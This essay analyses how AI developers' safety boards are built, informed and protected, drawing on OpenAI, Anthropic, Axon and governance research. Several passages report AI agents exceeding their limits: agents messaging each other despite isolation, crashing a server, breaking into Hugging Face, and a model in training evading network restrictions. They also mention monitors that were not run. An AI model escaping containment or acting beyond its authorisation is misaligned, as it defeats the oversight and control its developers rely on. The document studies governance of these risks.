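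The usual definition of board independence may miss differences that matter. In *It Pays to Have Friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) studied the 100 largest American companies between 1996 and 2005 and recorded social links between directors and chief executives, such as a shared university, home region or military service. Under the usual definition, 87 percent of boards were independent, but only 62 percent were when social links were also considered. The boards that met the stricter test paid chief executives less and tied both their pay and their jobs more closely to results.

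How directors are appointed seems to matter in a similar way. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. Where that share was higher, the chief executive was paid more and was less likely to lose the job over poor results. Directors who had joined under the chief executive did not seem to be much of a check, even when they were independent on paper. These findings are correlations, and a successful chief executive may stay long enough to see most of the board replaced. Still, they fit the idea that looking at directors' income is not enough to judge their independence.

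Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong risk management was at more than 70 large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and was paid well relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience.

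Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured by the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5 percent of trading days. Higher scores were also linked to lower tail risk over the longer period from 1995 to 2010. Cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and make safer loans, so the index might partly reflect a bank's culture. Even so, the study is probably the most encouraging evidence for safety boards, because it concerns rare and severe losses.

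*Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) compared 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. One reason was that these boards raised more new capital, which shifted wealth from stockholders to lenders. Investors would see that as a failure, but depositors and taxpayers may want a bank to raise capital in a crisis.

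Most of these studies measured what happened to stockholders, whereas a safety board exists largely to protect people outside the company. This limits how far any of the research applies to AI developers. Banks also have long records of loan losses and regulators who inspect them. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and researchers have no comparable record of AI disasters from which to learn which boards prevent them. The bank studies suggest that a strong, well-informed risk function is worth trying, but a developer can't use them to estimate how much safer it would become.

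One objection to independent directors is that outsiders know too little to be useful. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) examined American reforms of the early 2000s that forced some companies to add outside directors. Because the reforms required the change, the companies' earlier results were less likely to have caused it. Adding outsiders improved performance at companies that were easy to learn about and worsened it at those that were hard to learn about. The paper measured how easy a company was to learn about by how many analysts followed it and how well they predicted its earnings. An AI developer with secret models and few outside experts would presumably be hard to learn about.

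Expertise alone does not ensure that a board will limit risk. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks whose independent directors knew more about finance took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. Those directors may have understood the risks well and accepted them because stockholders stood to gain. A safety board loyal to stockholders could likewise understand a model's test results and approve a risky release.

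The combination that Ellul and Yerramilli measured is more promising. At an AI developer, it might mean a head of safety with high rank and secure pay who reports directly to a committee that meets often and has at least one member able to question her findings. The outsiders would need someone inside the company who could safely tell them the truth, but they would not need to know the model as well as the staff do.

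## What members can learn and what they can stop

A safety board with independent members can still fail if the members learn of a danger only after the model is in use, or if they learn in time but have no authority to stop its release. Better appointment rules solve neither problem. The members of Axon's ethics board knew about a project they opposed but could not stop it. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, but there is much less evidence that it learns what it needs to know.

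### The path of a warning

In the hospital example, the first person to know about the danger is probably on the evaluation team, which tests models before release. Suppose she finds on Thursday that volunteers broke into a copy of a hospital's network in 6 of 20 attempts with the model's help, and in 1 of 20 without it.

Her team leader passes the result to the management group that advises on risk. The group's summary describes a "moderate increase" in risk, which new filters should reduce. The chief executive hears that the group recommends release with close monitoring. On Sunday evening the safety board receives a slide listing a dozen issues, all described as under control. Nobody has lied, but the members do not learn that the success rate was six times higher with the model, or that nobody has tested the filters.

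| Step | How the warning can weaken | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation team tests the model | The team has too little time, or never looks for this danger | A minimum testing period before any release |
| The team reports to the management group | A set of results becomes a single rating | Sending the original results with the summary |
| The group advises the chief executive | Members settle their disagreements before they write anything down | Written dissents |
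| The chief executive informs the safety board | He reports his decision without the evidence, or reports it late | Sending the board the same papers at the same time |
| The safety board responds | Members run out of time or lack the authority to say no | No release until the board has answered |

A serious warning is less likely to reach the board intact the more people it has to pass through. If it goes from the tester to her team leader, then to the management group, the chief executive and the board, and each of these four handovers has a 90 percent chance of preserving it, it has about a 66 percent chance of reaching the board intact. A second route, straight from the tester to the board, would raise this to about 83 percent even if it worked only half the time. The gain is smaller if the same thing blocks both routes, such as a fear of annoying the chief executive.

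Not For Private Gain's reconstruction of the months before OpenAI's most serious known security incident shows how a warning can fail at an early stage. In May 2026, a team noticed that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, were exchanging messages when they were supposed to be isolated from one another, but the team did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity test but advised that OpenAI did not have to stop the test.

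The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. OpenAI has monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about any of the earlier problems. If it did not, its power to halt a release was useless. OpenAI was still testing the models, so there was no release to halt.

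OpenAI has since tried to speed up the first step with an automated system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The system adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it monitors.

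Part-time directors could not respond at that speed, so it makes sense to let staff stop first and explain later. A safety board can contribute more when management wants to start again. The three days between the server crash and the new tests would have been long enough for someone to call the committee's chair.

Management also decides who does the testing. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a summary of press reports. The work may continue, but a committee that had relied on the head of that team for information would have to find out who now had it.

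### Axon's ethics board

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018. The outside members knew a good deal about policing, technology and civil rights, but they could only give advice. Axon sometimes followed it, as in 2019, when they recommended against putting face recognition on police body cameras.

Axon later consulted the board about a limited trial of police-operated drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 the members voted eight to four against it. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to protect schools. The plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected, and members had urged the company not to go ahead.

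Nine members, a large majority, resigned. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced on 5 June that the company was pausing the project, and the nine published their reasons the next day. Smith described the drone as an idea still far from being a product. Axon later created a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council.

The members had known about Taser drones early enough to debate them properly, so a lack of information was not their main problem. Their resignations probably did more to stop the project than their vote had, although public criticism was growing at the same time and the two effects are hard to separate. Resigning also works only once, because afterwards Axon could design a new body without most of the people who had objected.

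A binding vote might not have been enough either. The members had voted on a trial with the police, while the announcement was about schools, so the company could have called it a different project. A veto is harder to avoid if it covers a type of product or danger, such as any armed drone, however the company describes its plan.

### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

The Safety and Security Committee also began as an advisory body. OpenAI's board created it in May 2024, six months after the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it, and Altman was one of its four original directors. Five senior employees joined the directors, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness (OpenAI, 2024). The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board, so Altman was helping to advise the board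 on how to check his own decisions.

Sam Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024, according to Morris (2024), *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns, and company leaders were to brief it on the tests of major models.

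The change made the committee more independent, but it also removed the employees who worked with the models every day, so the directors depended on briefings from the people they were checking. Keeping the employees would not have been a reliable solution, because by April 2025 only two of the five were still in the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

### The undertakings of October 2025

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring, which gave the two officials a chance to protect the committee. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes them.

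Under both documents, the committee stays in the nonprofit and can require OpenAI to reduce a risk by any means "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can therefore also require milder measures, such as another round of tests or a release to fewer customers.

That wording covers releases but does not mention stopping a training run or an internal test, where the attack on Hugging Face began. The committee may have that power anyway, because it oversees development as well as deployment. California's memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. But the memorandum ties this right to the practice before the restructuring, which outsiders do not know. OpenAI has to give the contract to California's attorney general and has not published it.

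The company's charter requires directors and committee members to decide safety questions by the mission alone, but this duty does not settle when a model is too dangerous. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A director might sincerely believe that humanity benefits if OpenAI releases its model before a less careful rival does. The duty also applies only once somebody recognises that a question is about safety.

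The undertakings allow most of the nonprofit's directors to also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair may not, and within a year the nonprofit had to have at least one other director who sat only on its own board. Neither document keeps the remaining committee members off the company's board. On a committee of five, three members who sit on both boards could outvote the other two.

Kolter, as chair, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He must receive everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they receive. This entitles him only to information that has reached the directors, so if the chief executive leaves a test result out of their papers, the clause does not help Kolter get it.

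Another clause, which could be more useful to the committee, requires the company to give the nonprofit the access to staff, models and research that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two cannot agree on what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could ask for its own team of testers under this clause, but it would need the board's support, and most of the board's members also direct the company that would have to supply the testers.

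The nonprofit has shown little sign that it sees a need for such a team. Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated in court in 2026 that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to safety research. According to Not For Private Gain, he described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. A grantmaker can still oversee a company, but it needs people who can check what the company tells it.

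### Kolter and Christiano

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence of how the committee works. He said that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority, including the two times it formally requested a delay. That may be because the executives respect the committee, or because it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. By 11 September 2026, Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

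Paul Christiano, who joined the committee that month, is much more worried about AI than most company directors. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He called these estimates subjective and said he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He also wrote that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour it can verify from outside.

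Christiano's appointment appears to meet the requirement for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. California's memorandum leaves a small ambiguity because it refers to a "current" nonprofit director, and he was not one when OpenAI signed it. Delaware's summary does not include the word "current".

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. According to a note below the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself in that role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal almost certainly applies only to his government job, since he could not do the committee's work while staying out of everything related to OpenAI. The announcement mentions no recusal from the committee's business.

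The arrangement gives the committee a member who can question a safety test without relying on the company's explanation of it. One drawback is that he can no longer help the government evaluate models, including those from other developers.

### Who decides on a release

A proposed release normally goes to the Safety Advisory Group before the committee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, describes the advisory group as a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the committee oversees the decision.

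Under the framework's first version, from December 2023, the leadership also appointed the group's members and chair. The current version, from April 2025, does not name the members. A spokesperson said at the time that Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI employee, had been leading the group for two months. Whoever appoints them, all the members work for OpenAI and depend on its executives for their careers.

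It is unclear what happens if the committee does not respond. The framework leaves the final decision to the leadership, which suggests that a model can be released unless the committee objects. The "effective approval right" in California's memorandum suggests that the release has to wait until the committee agrees. The difference would matter if the papers arrived the evening before a release and two members could not be reached.

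The framework predates the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain points out that it does not include the committee's power to halt a release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. In November the company was still vague about the procedure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It says the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, but it does not say when either must happen.

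A second policy has made the advisory group's position less certain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant to satisfy the basic requirements of AI laws in California and the European Union. According to Not For Private Gain, it leaves out the older framework's rule that the advisory group should judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

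### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, and it is tempting to credit the committee. Most of the public evidence points to management.

| Event | Who announced or explained it | Evidence of a committee decision |
|---|---|---|
| Two delayed models, before mid-May | Kolter, in court | Two formal requests |
| Two-week pause in some training, August | Altman and the company | None found |
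| Investigation of the attack on Hugging Face | The company | OpenAI said that the committee would oversee it |
| Eleven-day halt to training and testing, September | The company | None found |
| Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's head of safety systems | None found |

Kolter testified on 12 May, so neither of his two delays can be one of the later pauses.

The August pause affected reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models OpenAI planned to release. Altman said the company was keeping its commitment to intervene when models' capabilities grew faster than it could make them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

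The next halt came after a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

About a week after that incident, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI some credit but called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI later presented both the pauses in training and the decision on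 GPT-6.1 Astra as its own decisions.

The committee may still have played a part. Its members may have asked for a pause in private, or the executives may have expected them to object and acted first. Management could equally have decided alone and told them afterwards. A model that executives themselves want to hold back is a weak test of a safety board compared with one they want to release and the board does not. The two delays in Kolter's testimony are the only known cases that might provide the stronger test, and if nobody pushed back, they may not have been very hard cases.

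The decisions to go ahead might reveal more. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had intended to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level but had not done so, and Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising its safeguards.

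OpenAI began releasing Astra within days of the announcement. If the approval right works as the memorandum suggests, the committee must have approved the release, perhaps with conditions. Publishing the date and outcome of each formal decision would let outsiders see whether the committee ever refuses anything, without helping anyone misuse a model.

### Internal audit and direct access

An internal audit function is a group of employees who check whether a company's controls work. They report to the company's directors so that they do not depend on the managers they examine. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq does not. At many companies, the head of internal audit answers to a committee of independent directors for the content of the work and to an executive for routine matters such as office space.

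At an AI developer, auditors could compare a board's slides with the original test results and check whether staff followed the rules on pausing. In the months before the attack on Hugging Face, auditors might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors were not running on some of its tests.

Auditors would not have to check every test. If the monitors are off in 10 percent of tests, an auditor who examines 20 tests at random has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one such case. If they are off in only 1 test in 1,000, the chance falls to 2 percent. Auditing is much better at finding common lapses than rare ones. Auditors may also confirm that staff followed a rule without asking whether the rule was a good one.

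Employing auditors has drawbacks besides their salaries. Useful auditors would have to understand the models, so they would come from the small group of people that the safety teams also want to hire. They would need access to secret systems, which creates another security risk. Researchers who have to answer an auditor's questions have less time for their own tests, and may become more careful about what they write down.

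OpenAI would also have to decide whom its auditors report to. California's memorandum requires the company to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, while the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. If the auditors reported only to the audit and risk committee, the Safety and Security Committee might have to wait for a summary. Sending safety findings to both committees at once would avoid this. The committees would also need to control the chief auditor's appointment and pay, because an auditor who depends on the chief executive is in much the same position as the advisory group.

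Direct access is simpler. The evaluation team could write or talk to the safety board without asking a manager, and the board could question any employee in private. In the hospital example, the tester could send her result of 6 out of 20 to the board on Thursday afternoon. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly sharing is far too slow for a release on Monday, and only just fast enough for the problem at OpenAI, where the attack came about two months after the first messages between agents.

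Most direct warnings would probably be mistaken or minor. If a board received 200 a year and each took a day to investigate, the work would fill roughly one full-time job, too much for part-time directors. They could hire someone to sort the warnings, but that person could dismiss an important one, just as a manager could. Showing the members a short list of all rejected warnings would help. Some employees would also use direct warnings to reopen arguments they had lost, and managers who expected this might stop sharing unfinished results with their teams.

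Outside assessors could also inform the committee. In November 2026 OpenAI began admitting staff from four organisations, including the evaluation group METR, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The plan in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes discussions with employees and a procedure for disputes. The assessors depend on the company for access, though not on its executives for promotion. They would be most useful to the committee if they could report to it before OpenAI discussed or disputed their findings.

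Employees risk more than assessors do when they go to the board. A manager who resents a warning can give the employee who raised it duller work or a smaller bonus without saying why. A board that invites staff to speak freely would therefore have to keep checking how those who do are treated, perhaps for years after it has dealt with the warning.

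## Rules for removing members

Members of a safety board may also lose their seats for speaking up. In the hospital example, a member about to vote no will want to know whether anyone can dismiss her before Monday's release. But a company also needs a way to remove a member who never reads the papers or who passes secrets to a rival. A rule that makes it easy to dismiss a negligent member usually also makes it easy to dismiss one who disagrees with the company.

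### Six ways to lose a seat

| Rule | How it works | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal at will | Whoever holds the power can remove a member at any time, without giving a reason | A lazy, incompetent or reckless member | Punishment for an unwelcome vote |
| Removal for cause | A member can lose her seat only on stated grounds, such as misconduct or neglect of duty | Punishment for an unwelcome vote | A false charge; an honest member with poor judgement |
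| Expiry of a fixed term | The seat falls vacant on a set date | Members who stay too long | Pressure on a member who hopes for another term |
| Removal by fellow members | The other members vote her out | Misconduct by one member, without giving the company a say | A majority that wants to silence a dissenter |
| Removal with a second body's consent | One body proposes the removal and another has to agree | A single powerful enemy | Two bodies with the same interests; a bad member whom they can't agree to remove |
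| Abolition of the whole body | The company or its stockholders close the board or take away its powers | A board that has failed as a whole | Retaliation against every member at once |

If members can be removed only for cause, their protection depends on who decides whether the cause is real. A chief executive with that power can describe an unwelcome vote as neglect of duty, which leaves the member little better off than if she served at will. A court or an arbitrator would be harder to mislead but might take months, so the rule should say whether she keeps her vote in the meantime.

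A fixed term protects a member best if she can't serve a second one, because she then has no reason to please whoever decides on renewals. If her seat becomes empty when the term ends, the appointer can weaken the board by not filling it. If she instead stays until somebody replaces her, as directors in Delaware do, she in effect serves at will once the term ends, because the appointer can replace her at any time.

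Colleagues are often the first to notice that a member has stopped doing the work. On a board of five, the rule could require all four of the others to agree before they remove her. A single ally could then block the removal, which would protect a dissenter but also a negligent member.

Requiring a second body to approve a member's removal adds little protection if the same people run both bodies. Most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board, so requiring both boards to approve a dismissal from the safety committee would make little difference. State officials would be more independent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained the undertakings that protect the committee, but they could agree to relax them. Fortune (2026) interviewed one person who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes if its structure made it hard to list its shares at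 a reasonable valuation.

None of these protections helps if the company can close the board. Google ended its external council in 2019 without having to dismiss any individual member. A safety board's existence and powers therefore need at least as much protection as its members' seats.

### Removing directors in Delaware

Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders with a majority of the votes can remove a company director before her term ends, with or without cause. If a class of shares elects her, the holders of that class decide whether to remove her without cause. At Anthropic, the trustees can therefore dismiss any of their four directors, and the founders, with their 50.1 percent, can dismiss any of the other three.

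Directors can't dismiss one another, but they can usually take a colleague off a committee. A director removed from the safety committee is still a director, but she loses the role that matters most for safety oversight.

The default changes if a company staggers its board, which means dividing the directors into two or three groups and electing one group each year. Stockholders can then remove directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. With three groups, each director serves three years, and a challenger normally has to win two annual elections to gain a majority. In a 2015 case about the oil company VAALCO Energy, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a company that elected its whole board every year could not limit removal to cause. A developer that wants this protection for its directors therefore generally has to stagger their terms. A trust or nonprofit above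 the company has more freedom to write its own rules.

Anthropic plans to stagger its board only after most of the founders have left and their special share is gone. KSL notes that companies once used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, but that large American companies have mostly returned to annual elections this century. Once Anthropic's board is staggered, Delaware's default rule would allow directors to be removed only for cause. The charter's wording of the trustees' removal power would determine whether they could still dismiss their own directors at will.

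For now, public investors have little chance of removing directors. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its structure could make it harder for stockholders to vote out directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. This protects directors from a fund that wants faster releases, but it doesn't protect the three directors outside the Trust's control from the founders, who include the chief executive and the president.

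### How long it takes to capture a board

Suppose a safety board has five members on five-year terms, and one term ends each year. Someone who wants a more compliant board gains the power to fill vacancies but can't dismiss anyone. They can replace only one member a year, so they need three appointments to gain a majority. If all five members had one-year terms, they could replace the whole board within a year.

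| Board | Seats needed for a majority | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Five members who serve at will | 3 | None |
| Five members with one-year terms | 3 | 1 year |
| Five members with staggered five-year terms | 3 | 3 years |
| Seven members with staggered 14-year terms | 4 | 8 years |

For the staggered boards, the wait is the number of seats needed times the time between vacancies. In the last row, a term ends every two years, as on the US Federal Reserve Board.

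A three-year wait is a strong protection against a chief executive who wants to release a model immediately, because the model would be obsolete by the time he had appointed a majority of the board. But the three-year figure assumes that nobody resigns. Suppose each member has a 10 percent chance of leaving early in any year. After two years, the chief executive has filled the two seats whose terms ended, and there is a 47 percent chance that at least one of the other three members has also left, which would give him a majority a year early.

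The calculation also assumes that all five members oppose him at the start. If two already agree with him, he needs only one more seat, which may open up in the first year. Long terms work best when the first appointments were good and the members are willing to stay.

Nobody outside Anthropic's Trust can remove a trustee by declining to renew her one-year term, because the trustees fill their own vacancies. But three trustees who agreed with one another could decline to renew the other two and control all five seats within a year. With staggered five-year terms, they might have to put up with a dissenter for several years. Short terms make it easier to correct a bad appointment, but they also give a trustee a reason to stay on good terms with her colleagues, which can conflict with doing the job well.

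### Borrowing from independent agencies

Under American law, the president traditionally could not fire the leaders of independent agencies merely for disagreeing with him. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposes similar protection for safety staff at AI developers.

Caputo was thinking mainly of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its Preparedness team. In 2024 the chief executive appointed the advisory group's members, at most consulting the board first. Membership rotated every year, which left little time to gain experience, and OpenAI's framework did not protect anyone from dismissal. If the Preparedness team found a risk and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. Caputo concluded that the chief executive controlled the people who were supposed to help the board check him.

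He recommends that the board ratify appointments instead of just giving an opinion on them, and that members be protected from removal. A separate fund, independent of the company's growth, would pay for the work, so that no one would risk their livelihood by standing up to an executive. The groups would also report directly to the board or a similar body, which would make sure they did their jobs.

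Ratification resembles the Senate's power to confirm a president's nominees. A board could reject a weak candidate but could not appoint a strong one the chief executive hadn't proposed. A separate fund could secure salaries, but testers also need computing power and access to unreleased models, which require the company's cooperation.

A rule against dismissing individuals would not have saved the Preparedness team, which ended in August 2026, because a company can close a team without dismissing its staff. Removal protection would also have to cover the team's function, for example by requiring the board's consent before executives could move or close the team.

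### The Federal Reserve comparison

Caputo's most persuasive example is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. A president who controlled it directly might stimulate the economy before each election and leave others to deal with the inflation. The Fed's governors therefore serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause. The Fed also earns income from interest on government securities, so it does not have to ask Congress for money every year.

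These protections reinforce one another, because a politician who could either cut the governors' staff or quickly replace the governors could still put pressure on the central bank. Governors also cannot be reappointed after a full term, so they don't have to worry about renewal. But many governors leave early, so presidents fill seats faster than the eight years in the table would suggest.

A developer could copy the Fed's terms of office more easily than its income. A safety board doesn't earn anything, so it would need an endowment. Its legal protections would also be weaker, because a company's board and stockholders can usually change its charter, while a president can't repeal the statute that protects the Fed without Congress. The Fed also sets interest rates itself, whereas most of the staff whom Caputo wants to protect can only advise, and a developer could easily ignore their advice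 even if their jobs were secure.

Caputo accepts that, under his plan, safety teams could slow executives down and would use money that could otherwise go to developing products that might do a great deal of good. He regards these as ordinary drawbacks of regulation. He also thinks some outside regulation would still be necessary, and that OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 suggests institutions alone may not be enough.

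### Accountability and the Supreme Court

The main objection to protecting officials from removal is that nobody can correct them when they are wrong. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. He did not accuse them of misconduct, and the only reason given in their dismissal letters was that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Under a 1914 law, a president could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

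The Court ruled six to three that this limit was unconstitutional. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the Court left room for protecting agencies that exercise no executive power, but overruled whatever else remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same limit. The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner* (2026) reports that more than two dozen other agencies have similar protections. The Court signalled that the Federal Reserve was different because of its unique historical tradition.

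On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, stay in office while her case continued (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Trump said he had cause because of allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the Fed. She denies wrongdoing. Her case shows why it matters who judges the cause and whether a member keeps her seat during the dispute.

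Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned in *Slaughter* that the president must be able to remove officials who use his power, because otherwise they would not be accountable to him, and through him to the people. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" and thought it put the president above the other branches of government.

The ruling limits Congress, so a private company can still promise the members of its safety board secure seats. Roberts's argument is also weaker inside a company, because the chain of accountability does not include the public. A member whom the chief executive could dismiss would answer to the chief executive, who would answer to the directors, most of whom answer to investors. Caputo had already made this distinction in 2024, when the courts were turning against independent agencies. He argued that the executive branch at least serves the public,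 while a developer's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good.

Still, a member who can't be removed may misjudge the risks for years, and patients who need a delayed model can't vote her out either. The ruling also matters for any plan to make a federal agency the second body that must approve removals from a safety board. If that agency enforced the law, the president could presumably dismiss its leaders at will, so the board members' security would depend on him.

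### The failsafe over Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's stockholders can't choose its trustees, but they have been able to change or end the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the arrangement, call this a failsafe, while some critics and supporters call it a kill switch.

The Trust's designers provided three ways to change it. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the directors, because after that they would have been getting consent from a board they had largely chosen. A large enough majority of stockholders can also act alone, as a failsafe. The designers intended the required majority to grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

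Anthropic's public descriptions did not give the percentages. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes getting the company's charter from the State of Delaware instead. Until November 2025, stockholders could use either of two routes, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that had an AI model check the entry. One required 75 percent of the votes, not counting the Trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. The other required majorities among the founders and among holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy. The second route could be much easier, because a few founders and investors might agree in private even if most other stockholders objected.

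| Period | Who could overrule the trustees | Votes required |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | Stockholders, by either of two routes | 75 percent of the votes counted, or majorities involving the founders and preferred stock |
| November 2025 until the listing | Stockholders | Meant to be higher than before; exact figure not checked |
| After the listing | The founders together with employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | Not checked |

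When Anthropic's stock began trading on 19 November 2026, the Trust still elected four of the seven directors through its own share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A power to overrule the Trust also appears to have survived, but different people now hold it. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Employees vote on such special matters through their Class E shares, and he reports that each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

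The 75 percent figure can't be carried over to the listed company, because the founders' share and the employees' shares have changed who has a vote, and the choice of a new figure matters. If the founders cast 50.1 percent of the votes in a decision to end the Trust, nobody could reach a majority without them. The founders would need half of the remaining votes to meet a 75 percent threshold, and about 70 percent of the remaining votes to meet an 85 percent threshold.

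The change also eases critics' older concern that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could reach the supermajority needed to abolish the Trust. Each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but Mowshowitz reports that both receive non-voting Class N shares. If his reading of the failsafe is right, the executives whom the trustees are supposed to check now pose a greater threat to them than large investors do.

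### Does the failsafe make the Trust too weak?

Sceptics think the failsafe could make the trustees timid even if nobody ever uses it. Trustees who expect to lose their powers after one unpopular decision may never make one. Outsiders could not tell such a trust from one that had found nothing to object to.

Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that the threat of Anthropic's failsafe will hold its trustees back, but they mostly welcome this. They worry about guardians who appoint themselves or their successors and can sacrifice investors' money for a mission. The usual criticism is that such guardians may do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much, because they have no financial stake and do not answer to investors. In their view, guardians at Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI in 2023 harmed or endangered investors and set back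 their own missions. The failsafe should deter Anthropic's trustees from doing the same, and if it does not, investors can end the Trust and remove the directors it appointed.

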